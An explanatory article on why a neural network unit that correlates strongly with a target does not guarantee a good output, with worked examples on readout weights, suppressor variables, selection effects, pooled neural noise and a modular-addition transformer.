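# Why strong single-neuron correlations do not guarantee a good network output

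## Background: units, targets and outputs

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of what the photograph shows. It passes numbers through layers of simple calculating elements called units or neurons. For each input, each unit produces one number, its activation, which anyone with a copy of the network can record. The target is the quantity or label that the output should match. Sometimes a single unit's activations follow the target very closely, but the network's output can still be poor because it combines many units.

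### One forward pass

A network small enough to work through by hand can show this. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and must output yes if x₁ exceeds x₂ by 2 or more, and no otherwise. It has one hidden layer of three units between the inputs and the output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Hidden layers usually use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The activation function must be nonlinear. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* explains that a linear function of a linear function is also linear, so a hidden layer with a linear activation would add nothing.

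Let the three units be:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)
- h₃ = ReLU(3 − x₁)

For the input (4, 1), the first unit gives 4 − 1 = 3 and the second gives 4 + 1 − 3 = 2. The third gives 3 − 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

The readout, meaning the weights and offsets that turn the last hidden units into the output, computes one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. In this network the score for yes is h₁ − h₂ + h₃ and the score for no is 2h₂, with both offsets at zero. The input (4, 1) therefore scores 3 − 2 + 0 = 1 for yes and 4 for no. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Yes gets e¹/(e¹ + e⁴), about 0.05, and no gets about 0.95. The right answer is yes, since 4 exceeds 1 by 3.

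The calculation from inputs to scores is called a forward pass. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) write a layer as a matrix of weights in which each row is a single neuron. Larger networks do the same calculation with more rows. Lecture slides from Princeton University treat the readout as multi-class logistic regression on the hidden activations, the ordinary statistical method for predicting a category from a weighted sum. The readout receives the inputs only through the hidden units, and it uses all of those units together.

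A convolutional network for images slides the same small set of weights, called a filter, across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Most studies of selectivity count a feature map as one unit, but some researchers count every position in it separately and get very different numbers.

### Measuring a unit

The Pearson correlation measures how nearly a unit's activation and the target lie on a straight line when plotted against each other over a set of inputs. Write a for the activation, y for the target, and ā and ȳ for their means. Then

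r = Σ(a − ā)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where each sum runs over the inputs. The result lies between −1 and 1. Take four inputs to the small network: (4, 1) and (4, 0), for which the right answer is yes, and (1, 3) and (2, 1), for which it is no. Code yes as 1 and no as 0. The first hidden unit has the activations 3, 4, 0 and 1, with a mean of 2, so its deviations are 1, 2, −2 and −1. The deviations of the target are ½, ½, −½ and −½. The products add up to 3, the squared deviations to 10 and 1, and r = 3/√10, about 0.95.

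Doubling every activation, or adding 100 to each, would leave r at 0.95. A high correlation therefore means that some weight and offset would turn this unit's activation into a good prediction, but the network's readout may not have that weight and offset.

For targets that are categories, many researchers use a class selectivity index instead. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from similar indices in neuroscience:

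selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

Here μmax is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most, and μrest is its mean activation for the other classes. For a feature map, they first average over image positions. A unit with the same mean for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. The first hidden unit above averages 3.5 on the yes inputs and 0.5 on the no inputs, so its index is 3/4 = 0.75.

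Morcos and colleagues note that a unit carrying a little information about every class gets a low score on the index. A high score can also mislead, because the index compares means and ignores the spread around them. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on photographs from 1,000 categories. One unit had an index of 0.92 for Monarch butterflies, which means that its average response to them was about 24 times its average response to everything else. Yet its response to 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images was exactly zero. At the threshold that best separated Monarchs from the rest, more than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else. Other images outnumbered Monarchs by about 580 to one, so even if only a small share of them passed the threshold, they could far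 outnumber the Monarchs that did. The unit responds to something that is more common in pictures of Monarchs than in other pictures, but it does not reliably detect Monarchs.

### Measuring the output

Three measures describe how good the answers are. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the right answer has the highest score. Cross-entropy loss takes the probability that the network gave to the right answer, and charges the negative logarithm of it, averaged over the inputs, so that a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between output and target, and is the usual choice where the target is a quantity. Applied to the four inputs, the small network gives:

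| Input | Right answer | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Scores for yes, no | Probability of right answer | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | yes | 3, 2, 0 | 1, 4 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| (4, 0) | yes | 4, 1, 0 | 3, 2 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| (1, 3) | no | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| (2, 1) | no | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

Accuracy is 50% and the mean cross-entropy is 1.45. The mean squared error between the probability of yes and the coded target is 0.46. A network that always gave yes and no equal probability would have a lower cross-entropy (0.69) and a lower mean squared error (0.25).

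Accuracy can also improve while loss gets worse. *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a network with 512 hidden units trained to classify handwritten digits. After five passes through the training images, it classified 97.0% of the test digits correctly, with a loss of 0.68. Fifteen more passes raised accuracy to 97.7% but made the test loss much worse, because the remaining errors had more extreme probabilities.

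Correlation and selectivity describe a single unit, while accuracy, cross-entropy and mean squared error describe the output of the whole network. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss, and an ordinary loss has no term that rewards an individual unit for resembling the target. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term for unit selectivity. Their loss was the cross-entropy minus α times the average selectivity index of the units, so a positive α raised selectivity and a negative α lowered it. Raising selectivity reduced test accuracy in every model and dataset they tried. Lowering it improved the accuracy of one image classifier by over 2%, and in another they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy. Making units more selective therefore did not improve the network, at least in the convolutional classifiers of that time.

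### A good unit in a bad network

The first hidden unit in the table computes x₁ − x₂, which is almost exactly the quantity needed to answer the question. Any cut-off between 1 and 3 on its activation would sort all four inputs correctly, yet the network does no better than chance. On the input (4, 1), the first unit adds 3 to the score for "yes", but the second unit subtracts 2 from that score and adds 4 to the score for "no".

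Nobody trained that network, and a few steps of training on the same four inputs would start to change its readout. But real networks can also develop useful units without a readout that fits them. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) filled AlexNet's convolutional layers with random weights. Across 100 such networks, they found an average of about 250 units per network in the last convolutional layer that responded significantly more to faces than to other objects. (They counted each position separately, so that layer has 43,264 units rather than 256 feature maps.) They discarded the layers that normally produce AlexNet's answers, which were of no use for detecting faces, and trained a separate classifier on the recorded activations instead. The classifier did better than chance even with a single face-selective unit.

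A network can also give accurate outputs when none of its hidden units correlates strongly with the target. *Feedforward Neural Networks* prints the weights of a network with two hidden units that learned the rule "if x then y else z" for inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its outputs are within 1% of the correct values on all eight possible inputs. The correlations with the target, calculated from the printed weights, are about −0.37 for one hidden unit and 0.61 for the other. According to the textbook, it is hard to explain why the network works, even with so few weights.

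Cases like these raise several questions. If a unit carries a signal that the output lacks, where is the signal lost? What do the other units contribute, and would switching off any one of them make the output worse? Could a few well-chosen units produce a good output on their own? And if a list of correlations does not explain how a model gets its answers, what would?

### Why researchers look at single units

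The habit of studying single units comes from neuroscience, where for a long time researchers could record little more than one cell at a time. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had been listening to a single cell in a cat's visual cortex for hours when they inserted a new slide and "the cell went off like a machine gun", as Hubel recalls in *The life of the cortical column*. They later showed that certain cells respond to edges at particular places in the visual field. A cell's preferred stimulus, the feature that drives it most strongly, became the standard description of what the cell does. In 1972 Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* turned this approach into a doctrine that nervous function should be understood by looking at cells and their interactions. According to *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, he also held that perception rests on a fairly small number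 of active neurons among many silent ones.

The most famous examples came later, in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), which reported neurons that could respond to strikingly different pictures of the same subject. One responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to drawings of her and to her written name. Researchers still dispute how much can be concluded from such cells, and Feucht and Bau note that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the paper, has since come to doubt this line of work.

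Researchers applied the same method to artificial networks. From 2009 they generated images that would excite a chosen unit as strongly as possible. In a network that recognized digits, they found that early units responded most to strokes and late ones to whole digits. Later work reported units that responded to cats, lamps, the sentiment of a text and Spider-Man. A unit that clearly responds to one thing is easy to name and to show in a picture. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, saw this as a reason why such units had drawn so much more attention than the confusing majority. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, attributed the same bias in neuroscience partly to the limits of recording equipment. They cited studies in which clearly tuned neurons were relatively uncommon and ambiguous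 ones held much of the relevant information, especially when taken together.

Brains show a puzzle similar to that of the small network. In *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area*, monkeys judged whether a moving pattern was one surface or two sliding over each other, while electrodes recorded single neurons in a region that processes motion. The average neuron was less sensitive than the monkey, but the best neurons matched or beat it. This is less surprising if, as *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* argues, a cell that fires at edges represents edges only if other parts of the brain use its firing. Those parts may instead use the pattern across many cells, or the timing. It is hard to trace which signals a brain uses, but in a small artificial network this can be read from the readout weights.

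## How a weighted sum can lose what its best unit detects

The small network above goes wrong in its readout, and one formula shows where the signal is lost. Take any output that is a weighted sum of hidden units,

ŷ = Σ wᵢhᵢ + b

where hᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢ is its weight and b is the offset. Suppose somebody has already measured how well each unit correlates with the target y. The output's correlation with y then depends on the weights, on how much each unit varies, and on how the units vary together.

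### The correlation of a weighted sum

The Pearson correlation defined earlier is a covariance (the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means) divided by both standard deviations. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so

cov(ŷ, y) = Σ wᵢ cov(hᵢ, y) = σ_y Σ wᵢσᵢρᵢ

where ρᵢ is unit i's correlation with the target, σᵢ is its standard deviation and σ_y is the standard deviation of the target. The offset drops out because a constant does not vary. The variance of ŷ involves every pair of units. *Composite Scores*, a textbook chapter on combining the results of psychological tests, writes it as wᵀCw, where C is the matrix of covariances between units. In words: multiply the covariance of units i and j by wᵢwⱼ, and add up the results for all pairs, counting each unit with itself as well. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

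corr(ŷ, y) = Σ wᵢσᵢρᵢ / √(wᵀCw)

The numerator adds up each unit's share of the signal, with the sign of its weight. The denominator is the total variation of the output, whatever its cause. A unit with no relation to the target adds nothing to the numerator but usually increases the denominator.

In the small network, the softmax over two answers depends only on the difference between their scores, which is h₁ − 3h₂ + h₃. For the same four inputs as before, the terms of the numerator are:

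| Unit | Weight w | Standard deviation σ | Correlation ρ | wσρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| h₂ | −3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.50 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0.83 | −0.90 | −0.75 |

The three contributions add up to −0.75. The standard deviation of the score difference is 1.92, so its correlation with the target is −0.39. The second unit cancels the whole contribution of the first, and the third takes the total below zero. Both units are useful, but their weights have the wrong sign. The third tracks the target almost as closely as the first, but in the opposite direction, so it would help if its weight were negative. Reversing the signs of those two weights would raise the output's correlation with the target to 0.98.

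### Dilution and cancellation

Adding many irrelevant units to a good one can also hide its signal. Suppose a layer has 100 units with equal variances and equal weights, and no two units are correlated. One unit correlates with the target at 0.9, and the other 99 are uncorrelated with it. The output's correlation with the target is the sum of the units' correlations, 0.9, divided by √100 = 10, which gives 0.09. The good unit alone could account for 81% of the target's variance, but the output accounts for less than 1%.

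Giving the good unit ten times the weight of each of the others raises the correlation to 9/√(100 + 99), or 0.64. The unit would need about 66 times their individual weight to raise the correlation to 0.89.

A single unrelated unit can do as much damage as the 99 if its activations have ten times the standard deviation of the good unit's. The formula multiplies each weight by its unit's standard deviation, so a unit with a modest weight can still have a large effect on the sum if its activations vary widely. *Composite Scores* similarly warns clinicians that in a plain sum of test results, the test with the largest standard deviation has the most influence. Correlations do not show this effect because they do not depend on a unit's scale.

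Suppose that all 100 units correlate with the target at 0.9 and that their errors are independent. If half the weights are 1 and the other half are −1, the numerator has fifty terms of 0.9 and fifty of −0.9, so the output's correlation is exactly 0. The target cancels out of the sum, leaving only the units' errors. If all the weights were 1, the errors would largely average out and the correlation would be above 0.99. Units that all correlate with the target at 0.9 can therefore give an almost perfect output or a useless one, depending on the weights.

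### Units that cancel noise

Cancellation can also improve an output. Take two units, h₁ = y + d and h₂ = d, where the target y has a standard deviation of 1 and d is an unrelated disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first unit correlates with the target at 0.89 and the second at 0. The output h₁ − h₂ equals y. Its two weights are equal in size, although the second unit carries no information about the target. Subtracting the second unit leaves the correlation's numerator at 1 and lowers its denominator from 1.12 to 1.

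*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a hypothetical pair of recording channels, one that picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat and another that picks up the heartbeat alone. In a second example, two classes had means of 1.5 and −1.5 on the first channel and the same mean on the second, and the noise in the two channels was correlated. The first channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and the second had 0.04. The best linear classifier gave the uninformative second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output had a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

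Haufe and colleagues therefore separate filters from patterns. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the channels. A pattern describes how strongly that signal is present in each channel. For a single output, the pattern is

a = Cw / (wᵀCw)

which is the covariance of each channel with the output, divided by the output's variance. For the units y + d and d, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows the signal in the first unit only. The weights can stand in for the pattern if the channels are uncorrelated with each other and vary equally, but according to Haufe and colleagues, real brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels. They warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights as a map could remove the wrong tissue.

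However, a pattern relates the units to the output, which may be wrong. In the small network, the first unit has a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 with the target, but its entry in the pattern is −0.07. If the readout is a least-squares fit to the target, the pattern is proportional to the units' covariances with the target. For a poor readout, the pattern can differ greatly from those covariances. The best readout can also give no weight to a unit that correlates with the target at 0.9, if another unit equals the target exactly.

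Statisticians call noise-cancelling variables suppressor variables, and these also occur outside brain recordings. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model that predicts the disease may need age to correct the reading. The paper shows that, for two features with correlated noise, the best weight on the uninformative feature, relative to the weight on the informative one, is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the two noises and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If the noises are uncorrelated, the weight is zero. If the uninformative feature has very little noise of its own, the weight can be arbitrarily large. If the features were independent, the same weights would instead mean that each feature contributed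 its own evidence about the target.

Many methods for explaining a network's answers share this ambiguity. They score each input's importance, and one of the simplest uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the input. For a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, so this method assigns importance to the suppressor, as *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out.

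In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) tested a nonlinear case with three inputs, s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, where the label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The third input is independent of the label, but the best classifier needs it to remove d from the other two. The gradient and two widely used methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, all assigned it substantial importance. Their own method, which turns the weights around each input into a pattern, brought the third input's importance close to zero.

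### What fitting the readout guarantees

However, training sets the readout weights, and a fitted readout could always put all its weight on the best unit and none on the others. A readout with the weights that minimize squared error therefore cannot do worse than the best unit alone. *Prediction by Combined Scores*, a textbook chapter on employment tests, states that the multiple correlation R, the correlation between the target and its best-fitting linear combination of tests, is never less than the correlation of any single test with the target. In the layer with 99 unrelated units, a perfect fit would give all of them zero weight, and the output would correlate with the target at 0.9.

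The rule holds only for the data and loss used in the fit, and only once the fit is complete. Undertraining is the simplest way for the output to fall short of its best unit. Suppose the 100 weights of that layer start at 1 and are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If every unit has a variance of 1 and each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the best weights, the output's correlation rises from 0.09 to 0.18 after 7 steps, 0.61 after 22 and 0.89 after 44. The good unit's correlation is 0.9 throughout, so a network stopped after 7 steps would have an excellent unit and a very poor output solely because it was undertrained.

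The network may also have had a different training target. In a network trained to tell indoor from outdoor photographs, one unit's activation might have a correlation of 0.9 with the number of people in the photograph. Training gives that unit weight only to the extent that the number of people helps to tell indoors from outdoors, so the output could classify the photographs well but predict the number of people poorly. Even when the target is the same, the measure of success can differ. A readout fitted for the lowest squared error does not necessarily have the highest accuracy, and in the network for handwritten digits described earlier, further training improved test accuracy but worsened test loss.

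Finally, the inputs can change after training. The output h₁ − h₂ from the noise-cancelling example matches the target perfectly as long as both units contain the same disturbance. If the second unit contains a different disturbance of the same size on new inputs, the output becomes y + d − d′, and its correlation with the target is 1/√1.5, or 0.82. If the second unit's disturbance keeps its size but changes sign, the output becomes y + 2d and the correlation drops to 0.71. The first unit's correlation stays at 0.89 in both cases, so the fitted readout does worse than its best unit.

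A linear readout can fit its training inputs well and still fail on new inputs from the same source. With 99 units and an offset, the readout has 100 adjustable numbers, which are generally enough to match any target exactly on 100 training inputs, even a target unrelated to the units. The output's correlation with such a target is 1 on the training inputs, but there is no reason to expect more than about 0 on new ones.

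### Picking the best of many units

Searching for the best unit is also a kind of fitting. A researcher who correlates every unit in a layer with the target and reports the highest correlation is using the same data to choose the unit and to measure it.

*Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives a beta distribution with parameters ½ and (n − 2)/2 for the squared sample correlation between two unrelated, normally distributed variables measured n times. With 100 inputs, the correlation of an irrelevant unit is typically about 0.1 in either direction, and the largest absolute correlation among 1,000 independent irrelevant units is about 0.33. Increasing the number of units to a million would raise that maximum to about 0.47, while keeping 1,000 units and using 10,000 inputs would lower it to about 0.03. Using more inputs therefore reduces chance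 correlations much more than considering fewer units.

Chance alone will not produce a correlation of 0.9 among 1,000 units on 100 inputs, but it can on very few inputs. When n is 4, every absolute correlation between 0 and 1 is equally likely under the formula, so an irrelevant unit would reach the 0.95 of the small network's first unit about one time in twenty. That first unit's weights compute x₁ − x₂, which is stronger evidence of a real signal than a correlation on four inputs. Picking the best unit also inflates real correlations. If 1,000 units all had a true correlation of 0.5 and independent errors, the highest correlation measured on 100 inputs would be about 0.7, and most of the excess would disappear on new inputs.

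Choosing several variables and then fitting weights to them makes chance correlations larger still. In a genetics example from *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015), a standard selection method picked 25 of 47,292 gene probes to predict the activity of another gene in 90 people. The fitted prediction had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured values. Fan and colleagues argue that this should be compared with the best correlation obtainable from any 25 of 47,292 unrelated variables with 90 measurements, rather than with zero. They approximate the distribution of this best correlation and propose treating a result as spurious if it does not exceed the 90th or 95th percentile.

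For single units, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a limit on this kind of error. They reverse the search by fixing one unit and looking through a list of concepts, such as "cat" or "signage", for the one most similar to the unit's activations. Their theorem starts with a single concept, whose measured similarity differs from its true similarity by more than a margin r with probability at most δ. For a list of |C| concepts, they widen r until this probability is at most δ/|C| for each concept. The chance that any estimate on the list misses by more than r is then at most δ. If none does, the true similarity of the chosen concept is within 2r of the highest on the list.

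When similarity means accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit (reduced to on or off) agrees with the concept, the margin is

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

For 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, the margin r is 0.23 with 100 inputs and 0.023 with 10,000. The proof depends only on the number of candidates, so the same margin applies to a search through 1,000 units for the one that best matches a given target. Yan and colleagues have no formula for the margin of Pearson correlation, but in their simulations the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for accuracy. Some measures need many more inputs when a concept is rare. Recall, the share of a concept's examples on which the unit is active, uses only the inputs that contain the concept, so if one image in 1,000 contains it, 10,000 images supply about ten usable examples.

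Yan and colleagues also tested how stable such labels are. For one unit of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the best label varied between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage" as they changed the number of images from 100 to 50,000. They then resampled a fixed set of images 100 times and repeated the search each time. With a labelling method called CLIP-Dissect, the most frequent label for a ResNet-50 unit came up in 67% of the resamplings on average. With another method, NetDissect, the figure was 79% for ResNet-50 but 28% for a newer network, ConvNeXt.

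To deal with this instability, they propose reporting a set of likely labels and prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right one. The proof assumes that the right label is on the list and beats every other by a fixed amount. It also uses a binomial formula, which requires independent trials, but the trials all resample one set of images and so share its peculiarities.

### From a high correlation to a right answer

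Even when a readout's output correlates highly with the target on fresh inputs, its answers can still be wrong. Suppose the target y follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the output is 3y + 5. The correlation is exactly 1, but the error is 2y + 5, so the mean squared error is 4 + 25 = 29. Always guessing the target's mean would give a mean squared error of 1.

In general, with μ for the means and r for the correlation,

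mean squared error = (μ_ŷ − μ_y)² + (σ_ŷ − σ_y)² + 2σ_ŷσ_y(1 − r)

The first term is the error of offset, the second is the error of scale, and only the third depends on the correlation. *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square* (2019) notes that Pearson correlation captures neither offset nor scale errors. It describes an alternative that penalises both, the concordance correlation coefficient, which Lin introduced in 1989. For the output 3y + 5, the concordance coefficient is 0.17.

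Such errors are easy to fix once the target is known, since subtracting 5 and dividing by 3 recovers y, but until then they can ruin a classifier. If a network scores ten possible answers and one score is always 5 too high, the network may output that answer nearly every time, even though adding 5 doesn't change the score's correlation with anything.

Even with the right scale and offset, a highly correlated output may not be precise enough for a decision. At a correlation of 0.99, the remaining error has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.99²), or about 0.14, times the target's own. This error matters more when the alternatives are close together. Suppose a network must find the second largest of ten numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The second and third largest differ by 0.35 on average, and often by much less. If the network's estimate of each number has a correlation of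 0.99 with the true value, and the errors are independent, the error in the difference between two estimates is about 0.2. The network will put the second and third largest in the wrong order about one time in six. The same estimates would almost never confuse the largest with the smallest, which are about 3 apart on average.

Small failure rates also add up when a task has many steps. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.99% of the time. If the steps instead all failed on the same 1% of inputs, the whole task would still succeed 99% of the time.

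## How many weak units can add up to a good output

A readout can also do far better than its best unit. Suppose 100 units each have a correlation of only 0.3 with the target, so each accounts for 9% of the target's variance. If their errors are independent, their plain sum has a correlation of 0.95 with the target. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, the sum's correlation with the target is only 0.57, and adding more units of the same kind cannot raise it above 0.575.

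### Pooling and shared error

Both results follow from the formula for the correlation of a weighted sum. Scale the target y and every unit to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and write each unit as

hᵢ = ρy + √(1 − ρ²) · eᵢ

where ρ is 0.3 and eᵢ is the unit's error, which has a variance of 1 and no correlation with the target. Averaging N units leaves the term ρy unchanged. If c is the correlation between any two errors, the average error has N variances of 1 and N(N − 1) covariances of c, all divided by N², so its variance is

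[N + N(N − 1)c] / N² = c + (1 − c)/N

The correlation of the average with the target, which is also that of the sum, is therefore

ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)(c + (1 − c)/N))

| Number of units | c = 0 | c = 0.02 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.705 | 0.675 | 0.511 |
| 100 | 0.953 | 0.877 | 0.568 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.908 | 0.574 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.912 | 0.575 |

As N grows, (1 − c)/N shrinks towards zero but c stays, because c is the variance of the error that all the units share, which averaging cannot remove. A correlation of 0.02 is hard to distinguish from zero without many thousands of inputs, yet it keeps the sum below 0.912 however large the pool.

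The units in this example are interchangeable, so no other weights would do better than equal ones. But the same amount of shared error can be harmless in a population where its pattern across the units differs from the signal's. Suppose 50 of the 100 units correlate with the target at 0.3 and the other 50 at −0.3, while every pair of errors still has a correlation of 0.2. A readout that adds the first 50 and subtracts the rest cancels the shared error, and its output correlates with the target at 0.96, slightly more than with independent errors.

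Neuroscientists worked out much of this while trying to explain why the best single neurons in a monkey's motion area can match the monkey's own judgements, when averaging many such neurons should give much better ones. In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously while showing the same stimulus repeatedly. The two neurons' spike counts had an average correlation of only 0.12. Their theoretical analysis showed that even this weak correlation can substantially limit what a pool of neurons signals.

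If all neurons are equally sensitive and every pair has a noise correlation of 0.12, the formula above shows that averaging N neurons improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1/√(0.12 + 0.88/N). This factor is 2.8 for 100 neurons, compared with 10 if their noise were independent, and it approaches 2.9 as N grows.

### Why one neuron can predict a choice

Shared error also affects how well a single neuron's response predicts an animal's choice. Neuroscientists usually measure this with choice probability, holding the stimulus fixed. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* uses choice correlation, a simpler measure with almost identical properties. The paper defines it as the correlation between a neuron's response and the animal's estimate of the stimulus, for a fixed stimulus, so it relates the neuron to the output rather than to the target.

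Haefner and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, derived how choice probabilities depend on the readout weights and the correlations between neurons. For choice correlations and a linear readout, the relationship is

Cₖ = (Σw)ₖ / (σₖ√(wᵀΣw))

where w is the list of readout weights, Σ is the matrix of noise covariances at a fixed stimulus and σₖ is the noise of neuron k. Apart from scaling, this is the pattern from the previous section, computed for the noise alone.

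In a pool of 100 equally weighted neurons with independent noise, each neuron has a choice correlation of 0.1. If every pair has a noise correlation of 0.2, each neuron's choice correlation rises to 0.46. An additional neuron that shares this noise but has a readout weight of zero has a choice correlation of 0.44, even though it has no effect on the choice. *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* also notes that neurons that don't contribute to a decision can predict it through their correlations with neurons that do.

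A high choice correlation is therefore poor evidence that the brain uses a neuron. The whole set of choice correlations is more informative. If the readout is optimal, each neuron's choice correlation equals the standard deviation of the population's estimate divided by that of the neuron's own estimate. A neuron whose estimate is twice as noisy as the animal's should then have a choice correlation of 0.5. Haefner and colleagues also developed a way to test whether the weights are optimal without knowing the correlations between neurons.

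*How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?* (Pitkow, Liu and colleagues, 2015) applied this kind of reasoning to monkeys judging which direction they were moving. In the ventral intraparietal area, a brain region, choice correlations were especially large and were consistent with a population limited by shared errors, yet the area did not appear to influence behaviour. It is not obvious why a brain needs so many neurons if they share the same errors. Pitkow told Medical Xpress (2015) that the study did not address that question, but suggested that redundancy might let the brain reformat information and approach problems from different angles.

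Noise correlations between neurons tend to be positive, and stronger between neurons with similar tuning, which led some researchers to suggest that removing them would increase information. In *Information-limiting correlations*, Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014) found that removing correlations does not necessarily add information, and that only one kind, called differential correlations, limits it. These are proportional to the product of the slopes of two neurons' tuning curves, where the slope is how much a neuron's average response changes when the stimulus changes slightly. This noise changes the whole population's response exactly as a small change in the stimulus would, so no readout can distinguish the two.

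If I₀ is the information without differential correlations (the inverse of the variance of the best linear estimate) and ε is their strength, then the information in N neurons is

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

This is the same as 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε, so the variance of the best estimate has one part that shrinks as I₀ grows and another part, ε, that remains. In the example with 100 units and an error correlation of 0.2, every unit in effect responds to y plus a common disturbance with a variance of 0.91 × 0.2/0.09, or 2.02. A perfect average would recover y plus that disturbance, which correlates with y at 1/√3.02, or 0.575, the limit in the table.

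Such correlations are probably very small and hidden by larger, harmless ones, so Moreno-Bote and colleagues recommend looking for their effect on simple decoders. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, reported signs of them in how information grows with population size. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* points out that the original proof that only such correlations can limit information covered only certain noise covariances, and proves a more general version for samples of varying size from one fixed population.

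### A trained example: modular addition

Units that are nearly useless alone can produce perfect answers together, as happens in networks trained on modular addition. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. With 59 hours instead of 12, 50 plus 20 is 11. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task until they answered all 3,481 pairs of numbers correctly. Transformers normally use attention to compute from the inputs how strongly to mix them, but these used fixed, equal mixing, which makes them almost the same as an ordinary network with one hidden layer, here with 512 ReLU units.

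The paper's main network used the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Each frequency k has a corresponding ω = 2πk/59, which places a number a at the angle ωa on a circle. In a simplified version of the network, a unit with phase φ (its starting point on the circle) works as follows.

1. It receives cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ), which equals 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ). The sum a + b has appeared, but only inside a wave and multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference.
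2. The ReLU replaces the negative half of that wave with zero.
3. The readout multiplies the result by cos(ωc + 2φ) for each possible answer c, so the phase of a unit's output weights is twice the phase of its input.
4. The score for c is the sum over all units.

The trained weights fit this description closely. For most units, the main frequency explained more than 96% of the variance in the input to the ReLU. When Yip and colleagues plotted output phases against doubled input phases for frequency 12, the fit had an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.99.

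To explain why the sum gives the right answer, they imagined infinitely many units, one for every phase. The sum over units then becomes an integral. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, it is

∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is a + b, counted around the circle. A finite layer approximates the integral in the way schoolbooks approximate the area under a curve, with rectangles. Each unit supplies one rectangle, whose height is the unit's contribution and whose width depends on the size of its weights.

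A few phases are enough to see the error shrink. The integral gives the right answer a score of 0.667 whatever the input. With evenly spaced phases and equal widths, the score varies with the input:

| Number of phases | Lowest score | Highest score | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.000 | 1.571 | 136% |
| 8 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 18% |
| 16 | 0.653 | 0.693 | 4% |
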